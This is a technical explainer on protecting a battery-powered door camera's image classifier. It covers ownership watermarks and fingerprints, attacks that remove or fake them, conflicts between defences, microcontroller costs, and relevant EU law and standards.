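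The calculation holds only if the owner fixed the key before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, anyone can fabricate a perfect match with Uchida and colleagues' method. A dishonest accuser takes the suspect's weights, draws a random table *X*, and reverses the sign of every row that gives the wrong bit. All 64 bits then match, even though the accuser had nothing to do with the network. Publishing a dated commitment to the key prevents this.

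The key also has to be random. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how an accuser can commit to a key in advance and still incriminate an innocent company. The accuser presents adversarial inputs as secret test images, and such inputs often fool many separately trained networks in the same way. The commitment proves when the accuser chose the images but not that the choice was fair.

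One remedy is to stop the accuser from choosing the watermark freely. *ChainMarks* (2025) secures a watermark with a cryptographic chain. Such a chain generally starts from a secret value and applies a one-way function repeatedly, so the first value determines all the others. A judge can recompute the chain to check whether the accuser picked any of the later values by hand.

The accuser could still try many starting values in private and register whichever gives the closest match on other companies' models. With a billion attempts against one model, the chance of finding a match of at least 56 of 64 bits is about 24%. A longer mark easily prevents this. Requiring 112 of 128 bits to match lowers the chance per attempt to about 3 in 10¹⁹.

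### Marks for 8-bit weights

Earlier methods that make tiny changes to finished weights can fail on quantised models, because rounding removes the changes. *EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024) instead adds 1 to some of the stored integers and subtracts 1 from others, according to the bits of the watermark. In the door camera, this would change a stored weight of 163 to 162 or 164, and the real weight by 0.005.

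The method selects weights where a change of 1 does little harm but is hard to undo. It gives priority to weights with large values, since the change is proportionally smaller there, and to parts of the network with strong activations, where a thief can't alter many weights without damaging the model. It then uses a secret random seed to pick the final positions from these candidates.

Researchers watermarked language models with between 125 million and 70 billion weights, putting 300 watermark bits in each 8-bit layer and 40 in each 4-bit layer. On average the models lost no quality, and every watermark bit was readable. Careful placement mattered for 4-bit models. In one with 2.7 billion weights, marking random positions nearly doubled the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.61 to 27.88. Marking takes less than half a second per layer and doesn't slow the finished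 model.

To check a suspect model, the owner needs its weights, the original quantised weights, and records from the full-precision model. The owner subtracts the original integers from the suspect's and looks for the watermark's pattern of +1 and −1. The same comparison can give strong evidence without the watermark. If nearly all of the door camera's five million weights match the competitor's, the two companies have the same network. The watermark then mainly helps to show whose network it was, or which customer leaked it.

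The mark survived two attacks on the 2.7-billion-weight model in 4-bit form. Random changes to 300 weights per layer ruined the model's text but left over 99% of the mark. This is weak evidence, because each layer has millions of weights and random changes rarely hit the 40 marked ones. In the second, more informative attack, a thief who knew the method but not the seed altered 300 likely positions per layer, and over 95% of the mark remained.

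Zhang and Koushanfar didn't test fine-tuning or pruning. They argue that pruning a compressed model breaks it, and that the usual method of fine-tuning a quantised model adds new weights without changing the old ones. But a thief could instead convert the integers back to decimals, retrain the whole network and quantise it again with a different step size. The door camera's maker would learn more from a test of this on a small image classifier than from the published results.

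### Marking a model after its release

THEMIS, the watermarking tool for app stores, works on finished TensorFlow Lite files, which are built for inference only. Huang and colleagues therefore rebuild the file in an editable form and then calculate new weights for a late layer without training.

They stamp a secret pattern on some pictures and run them through the network. Suppose a stamped picture of a courier gets scores of 1 for resident, 4 for courier and 2 for stranger, and the mark should make it a stranger. The tool swaps the last two scores, then solves for weights that produce the new scores:

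$$W' = T_{\text{in}}^{+}\,(T'_{\text{out}} - b)$$

Here $T_{\text{in}}$ contains the layer's inputs for the stamped pictures, $T'_{\text{out}}$ contains the altered scores, and *b* contains the layer's constants. The plus sign denotes a generalised inverse, which gives a best-fitting answer even when no exact one exists.

Watermarking lowers a model's accuracy more when the app store lacks pictures like those the developer used. With the developer's full set, the watermark worked on 93% to 99% of stamped pictures and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. With a tenth of the set, accuracy fell by up to 6.7 points. With only artificial pictures, it fell by 3.5 to 12.8 points, which few developers would accept from an app store. The door camera's maker has its own training pictures, so it can avoid these larger losses by marking the classifier before release.

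A suspect model fails the check if it gives the secret answer on more than 40% of stamped pictures. The researchers chose this threshold after testing 100 marked and 100 unmarked networks, and it separated the two groups. However, finding no false alarms among 100 unmarked networks is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, so a store that scanned 10,000 honest apps could wrongly accuse as many as 300 developers.

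Huang and colleagues assume that thieves can't fine-tune or prune these models because the format doesn't support training. Their own tool weakens that assumption by making the files editable, and converters such as REOM weaken it further.

### A device that checks its own model

AttestLLM, in which a TEE checks randomly chosen layers for the vendor's mark, uses about 20 bits per layer. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an Arm board with 16 GB of memory. Generating text took 8.3% longer with 8-bit models and 9.3% longer with 4-bit ones, and used about 7% more energy. Average accuracy on language tasks changed by less than 0.2%.

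The coin-toss calculation doesn't apply to these marks. Unmarked models matched between 56% and 81% of the bits, probably because the system trains its secret table together with the model instead of drawing it at random. If an innocent model had an 80% chance of matching each bit, the chance of it matching at least 56 of 64 would be about 1 in 12, instead of 3 in 10 billion.

This matters less for attestation, because the device requires every bit in a layer to match, and no layer of an unmarked model passed. The strict rule also detects tampering. After the researchers fine-tuned a marked model on other text, 85% of its bits still matched, but every layer failed. A device should reject that model, but an owner looking for stolen copies would want to recognise it, so the same mark needs a different threshold for each purpose.

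An earlier system, DeepAttest (2019), handles networks with millions of weights, which is closer to the size of the door camera's model. According to Zhang and colleagues, it adds the mark while training from scratch and runs the check in Intel's SGX, which the camera's microcontroller doesn't have. A signed cryptographic hash of each layer would be simpler for the camera and would detect any changed weight without altering the model. Zhang and colleagues compared AttestLLM with running the whole model inside a TEE but not with such hashes, so it is unclear what advantage a watermark has here.

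| Scheme | Size of the mark | Effect on quality | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 256 bits in one layer | None measurable | The suspect's weights |
| Adi and colleagues | 100 secret images | Within 0.4 percentage points | Answers to the images |
| Zhang and Koushanfar | 300 bits per 8-bit layer, 40 per 4-bit layer | None on average | The suspect's weights and the originals |
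| Huang and colleagues | One secret stamp for many pictures | Loss of 0.1 to 12.8 points, depending on the data | Answers to stamped pictures |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 20 bits per layer | Under 0.2% on language tasks | Weights inside the vendor's own device |

### Fingerprints for models already on sale

If the maker sold its first cameras without a watermark in the classifier, it can still look for a fingerprint. It could collect pictures that its classifier rates as almost equally likely to show a courier or a stranger. A direct copy should give nearly all of them the same labels as the original, while a separately trained classifier will often label them differently.

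The owner of a random watermark can calculate the chance that an independently built model would match it by accident. There is no such formula for a fingerprint, so the model's maker has to train or buy other classifiers and measure how often their answers match those of its own model. Even then, two companies that adapted the same public network may share many borderline answers without either having copied the other. This could happen often, because many app developers start from the same few public networks.

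The false claims that Liu and colleagues describe are a problem for fingerprints too, since the accuser chooses the test pictures. Uchida and colleagues describe fingerprints as complementary to watermarks. The maker could use a fingerprint to decide which competing cameras to investigate, then rely on a watermark for the accusation.

### What each kind of theft leaves behind

A thief who copies the classifier's file from flash or memory also copies every mark in it, but one who recovers the weights with a probe gets some of them wrong. Uchida and colleagues' mark should tolerate small errors because it depends on averages. If every weight in their layer had an independent error of about 0.01, each bit's total would typically move by only 0.03. A mark that depends on single integers is more fragile. If the thief recovered 90% of the weights exactly, about 58 of 64 bits would match on average,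 just above the threshold of 56. None of the designers above tested a mark on a copy recovered with a probe.

Theft is harder for an owner to detect when the thief trains a substitute model on the original's answers. The substitute has entirely new weights, so it doesn't contain a mark placed in the original's weights. It usually doesn't learn the odd labels the owner gave to secret abstract images either, because the thief trains it only on pictures of people at doors.

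In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) train a network to use the same internal features for marked and ordinary pictures, so that a thief who copies its normal behaviour also copies the mark. The owner could then claim a substitute model as theirs with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries, and accuracy fell by less than 0.81 percentage points on average. But 95% confidence allows a false accusation in one case out of 20, so it is far weaker evidence than a 56-of-64 match.

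Huang and colleagues also report that their watermark survived three attacks that copied the model using its answers. They tested only models watermarked with the full set of pictures, so the result may not apply to watermarks made with less data, which were weaker to begin with.

| How the thief copied the model | Mark in the weights | Mark in the behaviour | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact file copy | Remains | Remains | Remains |
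| Side-channel copy with errors | Probably remains if errors are small (untested) | Probably remains if the copy works well (untested) | Depends on how closely borderline answers agree |
| Substitute trained on answers | Disappears | Usually disappears, unless the designer planned for this | Remains only if the substitute copies the original's mistakes |

### Removing a mark

Early tests suggested that watermarks were hard to remove. In 2019 Isakov and colleagues reported that watermarks could survive pruning and fine-tuning. Uchida and colleagues' 256-bit watermark had no wrong bits after fine-tuning or after they removed 65% of the marked layer's weights, and 2 wrong bits after they removed 80%.

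Adi and colleagues tested watermarks against a thief with as much training data and time as the owner. Watermarks present from the start of training mostly survived. Those added to a finished network were weaker, and many disappeared when the thief replaced the last layer and retrained the whole network, so it is better for the owner to include the watermark in the original training if possible.

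*SoK: How Robust Is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (Lukas et al., 2022) tested many published schemes against a common set of removal attacks, using small colour photographs and ImageNet, and found none robust in practice. Designers had usually tested their own schemes against only a few attacks. A thief may also need little data to remove a watermark, a possibility that *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) examines for watermarks in a model's behaviour.

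A thief can also add a second watermark. When Uchida and colleagues did this to their most vulnerable layer, 30.9% of the original bits changed. That would still leave 177 of 256 bits matching, which happens by chance less than once in a billion times. In the largest layer they tested, only 0.4% of the bits changed. The original watermark can therefore remain convincing, although the owner must still prove that it came first.

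Restructuring is a more serious threat to marks in weights, because it needs no training data and doesn't reduce accuracy. The thief can reorder the filters in one layer and adjust the next layer to match. The network produces the same outputs, but the next layer's weights are no longer in the positions listed in the owner's table. Averaging filters doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the mark independent of the order of the marked layer's own filters.

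Yan and colleagues (2023) developed a stronger version in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*. They add dummy units that don't affect the network's answers, for example because their outputs cancel each other, and disguise them as ordinary units. The dummy units interfered with the checks of nine published watermarking schemes. They conclude that the schemes need better checking procedures. An owner who still has the original network can start by matching the suspect network's units to the original's, as attackers do with disguised weights and public models, then remove the extra units and read the watermark.

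### A suspect model inside a sealed camera

To read a watermark in the weights, the maker has to extract the weights from the competitor's camera. The maker then faces the same obstacles as a thief, because encrypted flash or a TEE protects the stolen copy as well as it protected the original. A court might order the competitor to hand over its model, but the competitor could supply a different one, so an expert would have to run the supplied model and the camera on the same pictures and check that their answers agree.

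A watermark in the model's behaviour avoids this problem in principle, because the maker can buy the camera, print the secret images and hold them up to the lens. But Huang and colleagues designed their check for an app store, which can send exact digital pictures to an app. A camera adds glare, blur and cropping to the images, and outputs only a label.

The test still works if some answers are spoiled. With three categories, randomly chosen labels and 100 images, a camera without the stolen model should match about 33 labels. If the suspect camera matched 60, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 4 in 100 million. But many cameras first check whether there is a person in the picture, so an abstract image would never reach the classifier. The maker would do better to use marked images of people, and to test first whether its own camera recognises them through the lens.

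*Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) is about how a thief can interfere with this check without altering the mark. For instance, the thief could add a filter that gives unusual pictures a random label. If the maker uses the same stamp every time, the filter could look for repeated patterns. The filter would require extra computation and give real users some wrong answers.

Keys can also help trace a leak. In the scheme by Song and colleagues, the owner derives a different key for each user from a master key and the user's identity, so a key found online would identify the user it belonged to. A careful user could instead leak the decrypted correction factors, which seem to be the same for everyone because the owner can add users without changing the model.

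Even a perfect match shows only that one model came from the other, not that anyone broke the law. A contractor may have sold the same classifier to both companies, or the competitor may have bought it from a customer whose licence allowed resale. Adi and colleagues assume an honest judge who can run the test and keep the test images secret. In court, the judge would also hear the competitor's expert, who could cite the removal attacks by Lukas and colleagues and the work by Liu and colleagues showing that false ownership claims are possible.

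None of these schemes' designers tested a mark in a lawsuit, so their results can't show whether a court would accept one. The maker can strengthen its case with evidence that a thief is unlikely to have, such as the original training pictures, dated intermediate versions of the network and a commitment registered before the first camera went on sale.

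## Choosing and combining protections on a small device

The door camera runs on a battery, so its maker can't use every protection, and some protections interfere with each other. The table compares them, using overheads from the experiments already described.

| Protection | Attack it answers | When it acts | What it assumes | Known cost | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Copying from flash, the memory bus or an update file | Before | The key stays secret and nobody reads the decrypted weights | 0.02 seconds to decrypt 1 MB on a phone | Energy on a microcontroller |
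| TEE | Theft or tampering by other software | Before | No flaw in the secure code and, usually, no physical attack | From 0.07% more inference time (VECODI) to 2.8–4.8 times the time (Amulet) | Cost on a microcontroller with an accelerator |
| Masking | Power and electromagnetic measurements | Before | The attacker can't collect enough recordings to combine the shares | 4.7–5.4 times the area-delay product | Cost for a full-size 8-bit network |
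| Fault checks | Changed bits and skipped steps | During | The attacker can't cause the same error in both copies or avoid the checked steps | About 10 KB for checksums; twice the computation to repeat everything | Energy on a microcontroller |
| Adversarial training | Altered inputs | Before | Real attacks resemble those used in training | About 11 times the training computation, and some accuracy | Success against printed patches at a door |
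| Watermark | Use of a stolen copy | After | The mark survives, and the owner finds the copy and can test it | From nothing to 12.8 percentage points of accuracy | Success in court |

These overheads come from different devices, so they don't show which protection has the lowest overhead on a given camera. Adversarial training and watermarking suit a small device because neither adds work during inference, but they can conflict with each other.

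### What a microcontroller can carry

In 2024 Huckelberry and colleagues judged which defences would fit on microcontrollers with a few hundred kilobytes of working memory. In their example, a network that detects spoken keywords runs on a chip with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage, and leaves about 100 KB of memory and 312 KB of storage for everything else. Mbed TLS, a compact version of the software that secures web connections, needs between 45 and 300 KB plus a 16 KB buffer, so it may not fit. The AES cipher alone needs less than 1 KB of code and runs in microseconds.

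They considered secure boot, read-out protection, AES and adversarial training practical. They thought masking, continuous memory encryption and repeated calculation were probably too demanding. In the worst case they cite, masking took more than seven times as many processor cycles and eleven times as much memory. They also ruled out PixelDefend, which cleans each picture with a second neural network.

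Even the practical defences are weaker on the cheapest chips. On some STM32 microcontrollers with a Cortex-M0+ processor, read-out protection doesn't cover working memory, and write protection covers only 4 KB of flash.

Newer chips change some of these conclusions. The STM32N6 has 4.2 MB of internal memory, about 13 times as much as the chip in the keyword example, so even the largest version of Mbed TLS would take up less than 8% of it. Arrow's *STM32N6 MCU series* lists encryption of data as it passes through all the chip's interfaces, and STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6* says that TrustZone covers the accelerator as well as the processor. However, according to *STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 Brings Its In-House Neural-ART NPU to Bear on TinyML*, the company sells the chip both with and without the circuits that speed up encryption, so a device maker has to order the right version.

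DigiKey's *STM32N6 Series MCUs* lists an AES circuit that resists side-channel attacks, which helps protect the key that decrypts the weights. But the circuit doesn't hide the accelerator's power use when the accelerator later multiplies by those weights, so the earlier conclusion about masking still holds.

Accelerators can reduce the energy needed to repeat a calculation. Fanariotis and colleagues measured 5.949 microwatt-hours for one run of MobileNetV2 on a microcontroller's processor and 0.112 on its accelerator. Running the network twice on the accelerator would take about 4% of the energy of one run on the processor. The smallest network they tested, a digit recogniser, used about 50% more energy on the accelerator, so a maker that adds a tiny second network as a check might save energy by running it on the processor. Millar and colleagues found that moving data in and out of memory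 was a serious bottleneck on some chips, so a check that reloads all the weights could take more time or energy than its arithmetic alone would require.

Researchers have also designed protections specifically for small chips. SecureQNN (Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 2023) selects which layers of a quantised network to put in TrustZone-M by estimating how much work a thief would need to retrain them. IoTCloak (2025) uses a debugging feature of Cortex-M processors to detect attempts to overwrite the model in memory. Neither helps on a Cortex-M0+, which has no TrustZone, so Huckelberry and colleagues' warnings still apply to the cheapest devices.

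### When protections get in each other's way

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 networks to see what happens when an owner combines protections. They used three standard sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). Their watermark was 100 secret images from an unrelated set.

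| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary pictures: no protection → both | Accuracy on attacked pictures: adversarial training alone → both | Secret images recognised: watermark alone → both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% → 97% | 95% → 88% | 97% → 99% |
| FashionMNIST | 91% → 80% | 69% → 51% | 99% → 99% |
| CIFAR10 | 92% → 78% | 82% → 65% | 97% → 97% |

The watermark survived adversarial training, but the network became easier to fool. On CIFAR10, the share of attacked pictures that it got wrong rose from 18% to 35%. Szyller and Asokan suspect that memorising images with arbitrary labels leaves small regions where the network's answer changes abruptly, which an attacker can exploit. Training the watermark separately from the attacked pictures reduced the error only from 35% to 31%.

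Differentially private training weakened the watermark much more. It limits how much any one picture can influence the network, to protect the people in the training data, but this kind of watermark depends on the network memorising individual images. Recognition of the secret images fell to 36% on MNIST, 30% on FashionMNIST and 12% on CIFAR10.

Szyller and Asokan count all three results as failures because recognition fell by more than 30 percentage points. But a network with ten categories would match about 10 of the 100 images by chance, and the probability of matching at least 36 is only about 3 in a trillion. The MNIST mark could still be useful evidence, though it would be less likely to survive a removal attempt. The CIFAR10 mark was almost indistinguishable from chance.

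Radioactive data is a method that slightly alters training pictures so that the owner can recognise any network trained on them. In tests, adversarial training made the resulting mark almost undetectable. A fingerprinting method called dataset inference still worked after both kinds of training, but it sometimes wrongly identified networks as stolen when their owners had only trained them on similar data.

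Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, give two general reasons for such conflicts. A later defence may remove the weakness that an earlier one relies on, or it may overwrite the earlier one's changes. They used rules based on these reasons to predict whether 30 previously untested combinations would work, with a balanced accuracy of 86% (the average of the accuracy on combinations that work and the accuracy on those that don't). They describe adversarial training as suppressing watermarks like the one in the table, but in Szyller and Asokan's tests robustness fell instead.

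Some watermarks may avoid the problem. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that combined adversarial training with a mark made from adversarial inputs. The combination worked when those inputs were changed by more than the training covered. *Reliable Model Watermarking* proposes teaching the network extra knowledge instead of wrong labels. Another option is a mark in the weights, which doesn't require the network to give odd answers, but Szyller and Asokan didn't test one. The door camera's maker would have to measure accuracy, robustness and the mark together on its final 8-bit model.

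A mark in the weights has the opposite drawback, because a thief who encrypts the stolen classifier and runs it in a TEE also hides the mark. Huang and colleagues therefore designed THEMIS to check the suspect model's answers instead. The maker still faces an awkward choice, because the marks that are easiest to check from outside often weaken the classifier.

If a competitor runs a stolen model inside a TEE, the owner might still be able to identify it by measuring the chip's power use with a probe. The owner already knows the weights, so it could test whether the power use matches them instead of trying every possible value. This should be easier than extracting an unknown model, but the owner would still have to know how the competitor's software arranges the calculation. None of the watermark designs described here includes such a test.

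### A budget for the door camera

Suppose the maker uses the STM32N6 with both its accelerator and its encryption circuits. The 5 MB classifier sits in external flash, and its checksums need about 10 KB, or 0.2% of the chip's internal memory, so memory is not the main constraint.

Energy matters more. Lee and colleagues measured 7.1 millijoules for one inference with MCUNet, a small image classifier, on their STM32N6 board. They projected a battery life of 381 days at 100 captures a day. If the camera's four AA cells hold 10 watt-hours, or 36,000 joules, that is about 0.94 joules per capture, including standby. Suppose the door camera's larger classifier uses ten times as much energy as MCUNet, or 71 millijoules. Repeating every inference to detect faults would then shorten battery life to about 354 days, and a vote between three classifiers to about 331, reductions that many owners would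 accept.

Chip prices depend on the size of the order, so these figures are only an example. The maker plans to sell 50,000 cameras and can spend $1 per camera on security, which is $50,000 in total. If the chip with encryption circuits costs 30 cents more, the maker spends $15,000 on the upgrade and has $35,000 left for engineering and testing.

### Protecting the classifier from the competitor

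The competitor will take the easiest route to a useful classifier. If the flash is unencrypted, that means reading a chip on the circuit board or downloading an update. The maker should therefore start by encrypting the flash and the updates, locking the debugging ports and turning on secure boot. It should also spend some of the engineering budget on fault checks in the boot code, because one well-timed glitch there could defeat the encryption.

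Once those protections are in place, the competitor would probably train a substitute model on the camera's outputs, or collect and label its own pictures. Both are cheaper than extracting the weights with a probe, so the maker has little reason to pay for masking.

A watermark is worth adding next because the competitor sells its cameras openly and has a reputation to lose. The maker should choose a mark that can survive in a substitute model and that it can check through a camera lens. Adversarial training does nothing to stop copying and may make the maker's own product less accurate.

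### Protecting the home from the intruder

The intruder wants to reach the door without setting off an alert. Encryption doesn't stop them from buying a camera and testing printed patches on it, so the maker should spend most of its remaining money on adversarial training that includes patches and on tests with printed patches in front of a real camera. It can also program the camera to send an alert whenever the classifier is unsure, and prevent the classifier from unlocking the door on its own.

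A watermark is no use here because, as *TinyMLOps* (2022) points out, the owner may never discover a copy that a thief uses privately. The CIFAR10 results show that the wrong kind of watermark could even help the intruder.

The two answers share only encryption, secure boot and basic fault checks. To choose among the other protections, the maker has to decide whose loss matters more. The maker loses sales if someone copies the classifier, but the residents are harmed if someone fools it. A maker that considers only its own losses may therefore spend too much on secrecy and too little on robustness.

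Combining a watermark with adversarial training is likely to reduce accuracy. For a camera that takes 100 pictures a day, a drop like the one on CIFAR10 would mean 22 mistakes a day instead of 8. Residents who get that many wrong alerts may start ignoring them, including alerts about a real intruder.

### What law and standards require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network, though cars and medical devices fall under their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027, including protecting the confidentiality and integrity of data on the device, limiting the ways an attacker can get in, and supplying security updates. The Act lists home security cameras as "important"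 products, so a maker that doesn't follow the official standards will need an outside assessment.

This law does more to protect residents than to protect the maker's investment. It defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used without the permission of the system's owner. A competitor that buys a camera and extracts its classifier owns that camera, so on a plain reading the theft alone wouldn't trigger a report. But if someone used the same flaw to break into a customer's camera, the maker would have to report it.

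Article 15 of the EU AI Act deals with models more directly. It applies only to high-risk systems, which must have suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against adversarial inputs, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality where appropriate. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that EU amendments postponing these duties had entered into force. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as some biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It isn't obvious whether the door camera is high-risk. Recognising residents' faces at a distance might count as biometric identification, but sorting visitors by their clothing probably wouldn't. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but the maker must still show that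 the model is accurate and robust.

Standards give more practical detail. EN 303 645, from the European standards body ETSI, covers consumer devices such as smart cameras. Its provisions include storing keys securely, updating software and disabling exposed debugging ports. Under ETSI's EN 304 223, which covers AI systems, including those that use deep neural networks, developers should assess threats, protect their models and test them before release. In the United States, NIST's voluntary guide to adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2 (2025), describes attacks on inputs, training data and model confidentiality, and the limits of the available defences.

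None of these laws or standards requires an ownership watermark. The AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content concern a model's output, not who owns the model. A maker that adds an ownership watermark does so to protect its own business, and still has to meet its duties to the people who use the camera.
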